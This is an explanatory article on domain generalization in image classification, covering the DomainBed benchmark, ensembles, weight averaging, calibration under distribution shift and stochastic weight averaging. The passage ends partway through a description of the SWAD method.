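# Weight averaging, ensembles and flat minima in domain generalization

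## The problem, the benchmark and the three remedies

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a model on labelled data of several kinds, the source domains, so that it also works on another kind, the target domain, which supplies no training data. In a typical case from medical imaging, a classifier trained on scans from a few hospitals does worse at a hospital with different equipment and patients. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods over more than a decade, but most barely beat ordinary training on the standard image benchmarks. Three simpler techniques have often done better: averaging the predictions of several models, averaging the weights of several models into a single model, and steering training towards weights that can change slightly without hurting performance much. The gains from the third technique are less consistent, and researchers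 disagree about why any of the three helps.

The PACS dataset contains 9,991 pictures in seven classes, such as dog and horse, and four styles: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. Each style is a domain. A model might be trained on photos, art and cartoons, then tested on sketches. A sketch of a horse is a few black lines, without the coat, colour or background that a photo can show. A model that relies on coat and colour will therefore fail on the sketches, even if it does well on new photos. For this reason, researchers separate in-domain accuracy, the share of correct answers on held-out pictures from the training (source) domains, from out-of-domain accuracy, the share on the unseen target domain.

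Training must not use any sketches, even unlabelled ones. In this respect the task is harder than domain adaptation, where unlabelled target data are available. Without target data, every method relies on an assumption about what stays the same across domains, and nobody can test that assumption in advance.

The baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training. The developer pools the source data, ignores which domain each example came from, and looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss

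R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ).

Here f(xᵢ, θ) is the model's prediction for picture xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and the loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. Specialized methods change this objective to use the domain labels. CORAL, for example, pushes the means and covariances of the network's internal features to match across the source domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same linear classifier is best in every source domain. Both methods assume that whatever the source domains have in common will also hold in the target domain.

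### DomainBed and the result of 2020

Published results for such methods were hard to compare because each group chose its own datasets, networks and tuning procedure. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, the software suite DomainBed, which covers seven image datasets. Two of them are artificial variants of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and many later papers report only the other five. The last column of the table gives the out-of-domain accuracy of ERM in per cent, averaged over the target domains. These figures come from the paper's extended conference version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021).

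| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.5 |
| VLCS | four collections of photos | 10,729 | 5 | 77.5 |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product pictures, real photos | 15,588 | 65 | 66.5 |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 | 46.1 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 | 40.9 |

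The averages combine very different accuracies across domains. On PACS, ERM reached 97.2% with photos as the target domain, 84.7% with art, 80.8% with cartoons and 79.3% with sketches.

In the DomainBed protocol, each domain serves once as the target, so PACS yields four experiments. For these five datasets, every experiment starts from ResNet-50, an image network already trained to classify about 1.2 million ImageNet photos, and then trains it further on the source domains, which is called fine-tuning. The software splits each domain into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). For each method and target, it draws 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as learning rate and batch size, trains one model with each setting on the large parts of the source domains, and selects among the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new splits, starting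 weights and hyperparameters, and reported the mean and its standard error. The conference version required training 58,000 models.

The usual selection rule is to keep the model with the highest accuracy on small held-out parts of the source domains. This rule assumes that source and target resemble each other, which is in doubt here. An alternative leaves out one source domain at a time and selects the hyperparameters that do best on the omitted domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried an "oracle" that selects on data from the target domain. They do not consider it a valid way to run the benchmark, but it shows how much the selection method affects accuracy. On TerraIncognita, the oracle raised ERM from 46.1% to 53.0%, while the best specialized method reached only 48.6% under the usual rule. Better selection among ERM models would therefore have improved accuracy there more than any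 of the new training objectives did.

The first version of the study (July 2020) compared nine algorithms and found that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods in the literature. The conference version compared fourteen. Under the usual selection rule, ERM averaged 66.6% over all seven datasets. Four algorithms scored higher, led by CORAL at 67.5%, and nine scored lower. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, although in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points (65.0% against 63.2%) when models are selected by leaving out a source domain. They report, however, that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

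Representation self-challenging, a method that discards the most active features during training, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS. In DomainBed, which compares methods under equal conditions, it scored 85.2%, against 85.5% for ERM. Network size does not explain the drop, since the published result also came from a ResNet-50. It does help explain why ERM overtook some other published results, because some of the earlier work used the smaller ResNet-18, and the larger network alone improved ERM by 3.7 points. Many specialized methods also become ERM at some setting, such as a penalty weight of zero, so tuning can bring them level with the baseline even if the new idea contributes nothing.

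The result holds for this test, but the test has weaknesses. *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that using one domain at a time as the target is a compromise when each dataset has only four to six domains. Pretraining is a deeper problem, because a model that starts from ImageNet has already learned from many photos. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that pretrained weights leak information about the target domain, most visibly when that domain resembles ImageNet. The high score on PACS photos is consistent with this, though photos may also be easier. Training from scratch would remove the leak, but PACS and VLCS are too small for it. The problem is worse for models trained on web-scale collections. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that these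 collections cover so many styles that the supposedly unseen domain may be among the training data. A DomainBed score therefore measures how well a pretrained model keeps its accuracy when fine-tuning data and test data differ, not how well it performs on something wholly new.

### Two kinds of shift

Domains can differ in two ways that call for different treatment. *A Finegrained Analysis on Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that has to tell circles from squares and is trained on red and blue shapes. In diversity shift, the inputs change but the rule that links shape to label does not, as when green shapes appear in the test. In correlation shift, the relation between a feature and the label changes. For example, the colours may stay the same, but almost all red shapes were squares in training and half are circles in the test, so colour is no longer a useful clue. *Rethinking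 GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, an older statistical term for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, gave both shifts a numerical definition. Let p(z) and q(z) be the probability densities of a feature z in the source and the target, where z is a feature that does not determine the label, such as colour in the example. Let S be the set of feature values that occur in only one of the two, and T the set of values that occur in both. Then

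diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

The first integral adds up the probability of feature values that occur in only one domain. The second adds up the differences in label probabilities for values that occur in both, and its square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either domain. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. To estimate them, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell source pictures from target ones, estimated the densities of its learned features, and sorted the feature values into S and T.

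They measured a diversity shift of 0.81 on PACS, 0.92 on TerraIncognita, 0.43 on DomainNet and 0.17 on OfficeHome. Correlation shift was 0.08 on DomainNet and 0.00 on the other three. Diversity shift was therefore the larger of the two on all four datasets, though it was small on OfficeHome. They gave no figure for VLCS, the fifth dataset, but named it with PACS as a dataset whose domains produce diversity shift. These measurements don't rank the datasets by difficulty, since OfficeHome has much less measured shift than PACS but also much lower accuracy.

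Colored MNIST, one of the two artificial datasets in DomainBed, is the opposite case, with a correlation shift of 0.55 and a diversity shift of 0.00. Its digits are red or blue, and the link between colour and label differs from domain to domain. In the domain where the link is reversed, ERM scored 10.0% on a two-class task, far below chance, because the model had learned to rely on colour. Averaging several models is unlikely to help if they have all learned the same misleading cue. When Ye and colleagues compared 16 algorithms on both kinds of data, none consistently beat ERM on both. Success on the five usual datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle correlation shift.

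### Averaging predictions, averaging weights, seeking flat minima

The oldest of the three remedies is the ensemble. A developer trains M models with weights θ₁, …, θ_M, runs each of them on the same input and averages the outputs:

f_ENS(x) = (1/M) Σₘ f(x, θₘ).

An ensemble's benefit depends on functional diversity, the degree to which its members err on different inputs. For example, three models classifying a sketch of a horse as either horse or dog might give horse probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The third model is wrong, but the average is 0.53, so the ensemble correctly predicts horse. If one of the other two had also given horse 0.3, the average would have fallen below 0.5 and the ensemble would have been wrong. An ensemble of M models needs M times the storage and computation of one model.

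Weight averaging avoids that cost. Instead of averaging M outputs, the developer averages the parameters one by one and runs the single model that results:

f_WA(x) = f(x, θ_WA), with θ_WA = (1/M) Σₘ θₘ.

The M sets of weights can be checkpoints saved during one training run or the end points of separate runs. Weight averaging produced the first large gain over ERM on DomainBed from a method simple enough to combine with others. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averaged the weights at every step over a stretch of a single run. Its average accuracy across the five datasets was 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 65.3% for the best earlier result on each dataset, averaged in the same way.

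Cha and colleagues did not present their method chiefly as a cheap ensemble. They were looking for flat minima. A trained network sits at or near a minimum of the training loss, and the minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little, sharp if it climbs steeply. One way to express this is to replace the loss R(θ) by the worst loss within a small distance γ of the weights:

R_γ(θ) = max R(θ + Δ) over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ.

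Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an optimizer that seeks flat minima directly. The argument for flatness is that the loss in the target domain is a distorted copy of the loss in the source domains, with its minimum in a slightly different place. For example, a model with a single weight θ might have a source loss of ½kθ², where k is the curvature, and a target loss of the same shape with its minimum moved by 0.1. At θ = 0, the target loss is then 0.5 if k is 100 and 0.005 if k is 1. This argument assumes that a change of domain, such as from photos to sketches, acts like a small displacement in the space of weights, which has to be tested empirically.

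The effects of flatness and averaging are hard to separate in practice, because an average of points from around a basin tends to lie near its middle, where the loss is flat. A gain from weight averaging could therefore come from either.

### When weights can be averaged

A neural network is a nonlinear function of its weights, so the average of two good sets of weights may not be good. This problem can occur even in a model with two weights, such as f(x) = a·b·x. Suppose x = 1 and the correct answer is 4.

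| Weights of the two models | Their predictions | Ensemble | Averaged weights | Prediction of the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9) | 3.99 and 3.99 | 3.99 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| (1, 3) and (3, 1) | 3 and 3 | 3 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 4 and 4 | 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the top row, the two techniques nearly agree. In the middle row, they differ by 1, and the averaged model is better, but it would have been worse if the correct answer had been 3. In the bottom row, both original models are perfect, but averaging them produces a useless model.

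In general, we can write the two models as (a + u, b + v) and (a − u, b − v), so that (a, b) is their average. Their predictions are (a + u)(b + v) = ab + av + ub + uv and (a − u)(b − v) = ab − av − ub + uv. The middle terms cancel in the ensemble, which predicts ab + uv, while the averaged model predicts ab. The two techniques therefore differ by uv, which is much smaller than either displacement when both are small.

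Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the same relation for networks in general:

f_WA(x) = f_ENS(x) + O(Δ²),

where Δ is the largest distance between any member's weights and the average. In the toy model Δ² is 0.02, 2 and 8 in the three rows, and the gap between ensemble and averaged model is 0.01, 1 and 4, half of Δ² each time. When the weights lie close together, then, weight averaging is an ensemble at the price of one model. The formula makes no promise for weights far apart.

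Closeness between two sets of weights is sufficient for averaging to work, but it is stricter than necessary. It is enough that the loss stays low along the whole straight line between them, (1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂ for t from 0 to 1, because their average is the midpoint, t = ½. This property is called linear mode connectivity. Between (1, 3) and (3, 1) the toy model predicts 3 + 4t − 4t², which climbs from 3 to 4 and returns to 3, so the squared error never exceeds its value of 1 at the ends. Between (2, 2) and (−2, −2) the prediction is 4(1 − 2t)², and the squared error rises from 0 to 16 at the midpoint. A curved path of low loss is not enough, because the average may not lie on it. The model predicts 4 at (1, 4), at (4, 1) and everywhere on the curve ab = 4 that joins them, but it predicts 6.25 at their average, (2.5, 2.5).

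Real networks have many pairs of equivalent solutions like (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, gives a very different list of weights that computes the same function. Two runs from different random starting points can easily end in such mismatched arrangements, but a shared pretrained start makes this much less likely. In the toy model, two runs that begin at (1.8, 1.8) and take small steps towards the correct answer will both end near (2, 2) rather than (−2, −2). Similarly, large models fine-tuned from one pretrained network can usually be joined by a straight line of low loss, although this is an observation, not a theorem. DomainBed's protocol meets this condition because its runs share an ImageNet-pretrained start.

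Ramé and colleagues tested how well the approximation holds when the weights come from separate fine-tuning runs and lie further apart. They trained on three domains of OfficeHome, used art as the target, and combined two to nine models. The averaged models were slightly but consistently more accurate than the corresponding ensembles. Even when the runs shared a starting point, however, the averaged model could perform poorly if their hyperparameters, such as learning rates, were extremely different, so they kept the hyperparameters within a mild range.

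## Deep ensembles when the data shift

Averaging the weights of networks trained from different random starting points rarely produces a useful network, but a developer can always average their predictions. A group of networks combined this way is called a deep ensemble, and Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Their main goal, ahead of accuracy, was to produce probabilities that a user could rely on, even for data unlike the training data, because single networks tend to be overconfident.

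To build a deep ensemble, the developer picks one network design and draws M sets of random starting weights. The developer then trains each network separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, and averages the M predicted probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5. The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, meets this condition. Adversarial training, which is optional, adds copies of the training inputs, each changed slightly in a direction that raises the loss.

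Older ensembles, often of decision trees, used bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. Random initialization and shuffling made the members differ enough, because a neural network's loss has many minima and separate runs end in different ones.

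### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

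Here n_b of the n predictions fall into bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are correct, and conf_b is their mean confidence. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are correct. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.06.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a classifier that ignores the picture and always predicts the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Researchers therefore also report log loss and the Brier score, two proper scoring rules that reward accuracy and calibration together. Lower values are better for both. Log loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gave the correct class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the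 predicted probabilities and the correct answer, Σ_k (p_k − t_k)², where t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

### The comparison of 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of such methods on shifted data. They compared an ordinary network with six alternatives:

- temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence of a trained network;
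- a deep ensemble of ten networks;
- dropout at test time, which switches off random units and averages many passes through one network;
- variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight and averages the predictions of sampled weights;
- versions of dropout and variational inference that affect only the last layer.

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. If the scores for two classes differ by 4, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.88 with T = 2. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data from the training distribution. Scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

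For the main image tests, Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as Gaussian blur, each at five intensities, which gave 80 versions of each test set. The table summarizes the results across these versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median Brier score | CIFAR-10: median ECE | CIFAR-10: upper-quartile ECE | ImageNet: median Brier score | ImageNet: median ECE | ImageNet: upper-quartile ECE |
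|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.766 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
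| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the distortion grew, but ensembles remained the most accurate. They also had the lowest median log loss, with 0.653 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.120 for the ordinary network, and 2.446 on ImageNet, compared with 2.912.

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted pictures. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, its ECE was 0.022, better than the ensemble's 0.031. Its advantage disappeared as the shift grew, and at the upper quartile its ECE was 0.180, against 0.110 for the ensemble. This happened because T stays fixed after the developer chooses it. If a network is right 88% of the time when its scores differ by 4, T = 2 is the correct setting. If blur then cuts accuracy to 60% while the scores stay the same, the network is overconfident by 28 points.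 In domain generalization, the developer has no target data with which to choose a new T. Ensemble members tend to disagree more on distorted pictures, which lowers the average confidence there.

Results on the other tests were less uniform. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, variational inference coped best with strong shifts, although it was the least accurate method on the unaltered digits. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger problems such as ImageNet. They also tested click prediction on 37 million online advertisements, replacing category values at random to create a shift. Temperature scaling gave a worse median Brier score there (0.391) than no correction (0.385). The ensemble's score was 0.366, but its median ECE of 0.100 was slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.097, and dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60%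 of the values were random. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed known and unknown classes, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

Most of the benefit came from the first five members, though adding more, up to 50, still helped slightly. The image distortions change the inputs but leave the labels valid, so these results concern diversity shift, not correlation shift.

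### What averaging guarantees

One benefit of averaging probabilities is a mathematical certainty. Suppose that one member gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. Their log losses are 0.105 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.655. The ensemble gives the true class 0.6, for a loss of 0.511. In general,

−ln((1/M) Σₘ pₘ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ (−ln pₘ),

where pₘ is the probability that member m gives to the true class. The inequality, an instance of Jensen's inequality, holds because the curve −ln p bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies above it. It applies to every single input, and therefore to any dataset, in-domain or out-of-domain.

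The Brier score has the same property, and the improvement exactly equals the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the classes. With two classes, the members in the example score 0.02 and 0.98, a mean of 0.50, while the ensemble scores 0.32. The difference is 0.18 because the variance is 0.09 for each class.

The guarantee compares the ensemble with the average member. The best member may do better than the ensemble, as the one with a loss of 0.105 does here, but the developer cannot tell in advance which member will be best on an unseen domain. The guarantee also does not cover accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and three members give the true class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two members classify the example correctly, but the ensemble gets it wrong because the average probability is 0.37. The ensemble's log loss is still 0.985, lower than the members' mean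 of 1.216.

Ensembling can even make calibration worse. Suppose two models each use a different clue to answer a yes-or-no question. Each clue is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, and each model gives its answer a probability of 0.8, so both are perfectly calibrated. The models agree on 68% of the questions. On these, the ensemble's confidence is 0.8, but its answer is right 94% of the time. On the other 32%, the ensemble gives each answer a probability of 0.5, which is no better than a guess.

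| | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 80% | 0.500 | 0 |
| Ensemble | 80% | 0.429 | 0.096 |

The ensemble has a lower log loss, the same accuracy and worse calibration, because it is underconfident whenever its members agree.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved that this is a general effect for two-class problems. They defined a score DC that is positive for overconfident models, negative for underconfident ones and zero for calibrated ones, and showed that averaging always lowers it unless the members are identical:

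DC(ensemble) = (1/M) Σₘ DC(pₘ) − (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²].

Here pₘ is the probability that member m gives to one fixed class, and E is the average over inputs. The more the members differ, the less confident the ensemble becomes. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident but worsens it if they are already calibrated or underconfident. In experiments, ensembles of 30 networks trained on small datasets were consistently less confident than their members.

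The harm is easiest to see with mixup, a training method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels and typically produces underconfident networks. Rahaman and Thiery trained with mixup on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and averaged twenty models drawn by dropout. The ECE rose from 4.9% for the individual models to 9.1% for the average. They recommend averaging first and then fitting a single temperature to the result, which in their tests with little data could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, a theoretical paper from 2021, gives the same advice and shows that calibrated members are not enough because the ensemble itself needs the correction.

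### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of four networks has four times as many parameters as one of its members, so its advantage over that member might come from size alone. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept that ensembles beat their members but argue that an ensemble should be compared with a single larger network that is equally accurate in-domain.

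Earlier researchers had found that when the out-of-domain accuracy of single networks is plotted against their in-domain accuracy, the points lie close to a straight line, so one accuracy predicts the other. The main test by Abe and colleagues was whether ensembles lie above this line, as they would if they had a special kind of robustness. They gathered 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, trained more to form ensembles of four, and tested them all on shifted data. These data included new pictures of the same classes from another collection, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and distorted pictures.

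The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. Lines fitted separately to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. The same was true of log loss, the Brier score and a calibration measure that squares the errors, and of ensembles that mixed different network designs. ECE could not be tested this way because a single network's in-domain ECE barely predicts its out-of-domain ECE.

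Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single network of the same depth and four times the width. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 in-domain and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The ensemble and the wide network improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with their improvements correlated at 0.81 in-domain and 0.76 on the new set.

A further experiment examined disagreement between members, which many researchers had taken as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Members disagreed more on shifted data. But for inputs on which the individual members were equally unsure, they disagreed almost equally in-domain and out-of-domain, so disagreement added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) likewise reports that disagreement is a poor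 sign of unfamiliar inputs for large ImageNet networks. Ensembles still detected such inputs better than single models, which the paper attributes to members making different detection errors that partly cancel.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) gives theoretical support for the objection. It studies models that compute fixed random features of the input and train only the final layer, assuming that each ensemble member has more features than training examples and is trained without regularization. An infinite ensemble then makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and a finite ensemble is likely to be close to a single model with the same total number of parameters. This holds for each individual input, so it also applies to shifted data. The theory does not cover networks that learn their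 features, though Dern and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same pattern in experiments with ordinary networks.

The best evidence against the objection predates it. To test whether size explained their results, Ovadia and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters in each layer. Under medium and strong distortion, these wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals. The test is weaker than Abe and colleagues' because doubling the filters gives only about four times as many weights, while the ensemble has ten times as many, and because the comparison did not match in-domain accuracy. Still, it shows that a larger network does not automatically bring the benefits of an ensemble.

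Abe and colleagues call ensembles a reliable way to improve a network and concede that a single network of matching accuracy is not always easy to train. They attribute the ensembles' out-of-domain gain to better overall accuracy. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to domain generalization. None of the shifts they tested resembles the change from photos to sketches. Ensembles also raise accuracy on DomainBed, but a larger single network would need its own pretraining before it could be compared with them there.

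If disagreement has no special value, forcing ensemble members to disagree should not help much. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes later work by Abe and colleagues in which encouraging disagreement made ensembles of large networks worse. A penalty on agreement affects correct predictions as well as wrong ones, so the individual members perform worse. In contrast, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*, report that encouraging diversity improved the results of fine-tuned vision models on VTAB-1K, a set of image classification tasks. But their method also seeks flat minima, so the gain may not come from diversity. VTAB-1K also tests how well a model adapts to new tasks, not how well it performs on an unseen domain.

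### Realistic shifts and fine-tuned models

Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real changes of domain. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models and tested calibration on eight datasets with more natural shifts. Several of these shifts closely resemble domain generalization. In one, the models were trained to classify tissue samples from three hospitals and tested on samples from two others. In another, they were trained on the real photos in DomainNet and tested on its other five styles, which include clipart and sketches.

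Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three models picked at random from one of two pools. One pool held networks of six designs trained from scratch, and the other held models fine-tuned from large pretrained vision models such as CLIP and DINOv2. Ensembles from both pools were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever calibration method they used. The ensembles of fine-tuned models did best overall.

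These tests also qualify the advice to average first and calibrate afterwards. That order gave the lower ECE in-domain on five of the eight datasets, but under shift it was consistently better to fit a temperature to each member and then average. This is probably because averaged models are underconfident. In the example with the two clues, the members agree with a confidence of 0.8 and are right 94% of the time, so their accuracy on those questions could fall by 14 points before the ensemble became overconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging would remove this margin.

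*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) gives another reason to calibrate the members first. It combines a standard model with a more robust one by adding their raw scores, so a model with inflated scores would dominate the sum. In-domain calibration puts their scores on the same scale. The ensemble can still work poorly if one member is much more miscalibrated than the other on the target data, which happened on one real dataset.

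Roschewitz and colleagues also found that adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, with labels that spread the probability evenly over all classes, made single models better calibrated under shift but often made ensembles worse. Training the ensemble members with two penalties on extreme probabilities greatly improved calibration under shift for ensembles that received no later calibration, but it raised their in-domain ECE on five datasets.

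The fine-tuned members in this study could come from different pretrained models, which makes them more varied than members that share one pretrained model, as is the case on DomainBed. There is less evidence on ensembles of the second kind. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) tests ensembles of four models fine-tuned from DINOv2. They were more accurate than a single model on every dataset and well calibrated on most, but poorly calibrated on Oxford Pets, where fine-tuning lasted only about 200 steps. These results are for ordinary test data, not data from a new domain.

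*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tests an ensemble on increasingly distorted images. Its method turns one pretrained vision transformer into an ensemble of four by modifying the normalization layers and then briefly fine-tuning. As the distortion increased, the ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) stayed roughly steady, while that of a single model kept rising. This result comes from the paper that proposed the method, and the ensemble members share most of their weights, so it is only indirect evidence about ordinary ensembles.

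Gains were smaller for satellite images under cloud. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling helped on clear images but not under heavy cloud, where the mean ECE of models pretrained on satellite data went from 0.400 to 0.403. Deep ensembles only partly reduced the calibration error. All the pretrained networks stayed frozen and only the layers on top of them were trained, so full fine-tuning might give a different result.

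Pretrained models can also make such similar predictions that combining them adds little. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) combined six models for recognizing brain tumours in MRI scans. The ensembles reached accuracies between 95.4% and 95.8%, none significantly better than the best single model, and 97.8% to 98.4% of their predictions were identical to that model's. These figures come from in-domain scans, on which the models made few errors that an ensemble could correct.

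## SWAD and dense averaging along one training run

Averaging the weights from different points in a single training run avoids the extra computation that an ensemble needs for training and prediction. SWAD applied this idea to DomainBed by adapting an older technique called stochastic weight averaging (SWA).

### Stochastic weight averaging

Ruppert and Polyak proposed averaging the successive steps of an optimizer around 1990, as *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) recounts. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, turned the idea into a practical recipe for neural networks. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. The developer usually lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, so that the weights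 settle down. In SWA the updates stay large enough to keep the weights moving:

1. Train the network as usual, for all of the planned epochs (passes over the training data) or for about 75% of them.
2. Continue with a learning rate that is either constant or cyclical. In each cycle the rate falls in a straight line from a high value to a low one, then jumps back up.
3. Save the weights θ after every epoch, or at the low point of every cycle, and add them to a running average: θ_SWA ← (n·θ_SWA + θ)/(n + 1), where n is the number of checkpoints already in the average.
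4. Run the training data through the averaged network once more to compute its batch normalization statistics.

The last step applies only to networks with batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal signals using means and standard deviations collected during training. The statistics collected for the individual checkpoints do not match those of the averaged network.

Ten epochs of SWA improved the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 0.8 points. The gains were over 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and over 0.4 on CIFAR-10. All of these are in-domain results.

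Izmailov and colleagues explain the gains by where SGD travels. Under simplifying assumptions, the weights it visits at a constant learning rate behave like samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all such samples lie at about the same distance from the centre, so a single checkpoint is almost never close to it. Averaging M independent checkpoints divides the typical distance from the centre by √M, so averaging ten reduces it to about 32% of a single checkpoint's distance.

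The averaged network often had a slightly higher training loss than the SGD solution but a lower test error. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to a small shift between the training loss and the test error, which makes a central point safer than one at the edge. This is the flat-minima argument applied to training and test data from the same domain. To check whether the averaged solution was flatter, they moved away from both solutions in ten random directions on CIFAR-100. Loss and error rose more slowly around the averaged solution.

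### Where SWAD starts and stops

Cha and colleagues give two reasons why SWA fits DomainBed poorly. First, it usually averages fewer than ten checkpoints, too few to find the middle of a flat region in a space of about 23 million dimensions, one for each weight of a ResNet-50. Second, training is short. DomainBed's standard 5,000 steps amount to less than two epochs on DomainNet, so saving one checkpoint per epoch leaves almost nothing to average.

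The other reason is overfitting. On small datasets such as PACS and VLCS, the validation loss starts to rise after a few epochs. An epoch on PACS takes 83 steps, and ERM reached its best in-domain accuracy within the first six of roughly sixty epochs. SWA collects its checkpoints late in training, when the weights have already overfitted.

SWAD therefore averages the weights after every training step, and it chooses the stretch of training from the validation loss L, measured on the held-out parts of the source domains. It works as follows:

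1. Fine-tune the pretrained network at a constant learning rate and measure L at regular intervals.
2. Start averaging at the first measurement t_s that the next N_s − 1 measurements do not improve on: min L(t_s + i) = L(t_s) for i from 0 to N_s − 1.
3. Stop at the first measurement t_e that begins a run of N_e losses above a threshold: min L(t_e + i) > r·L(t_s) for i from 0 to N_e − 1.
4. Average the weights from every training step between these two points. If the loss never stays above the threshold for long enough, continue to the end of training.

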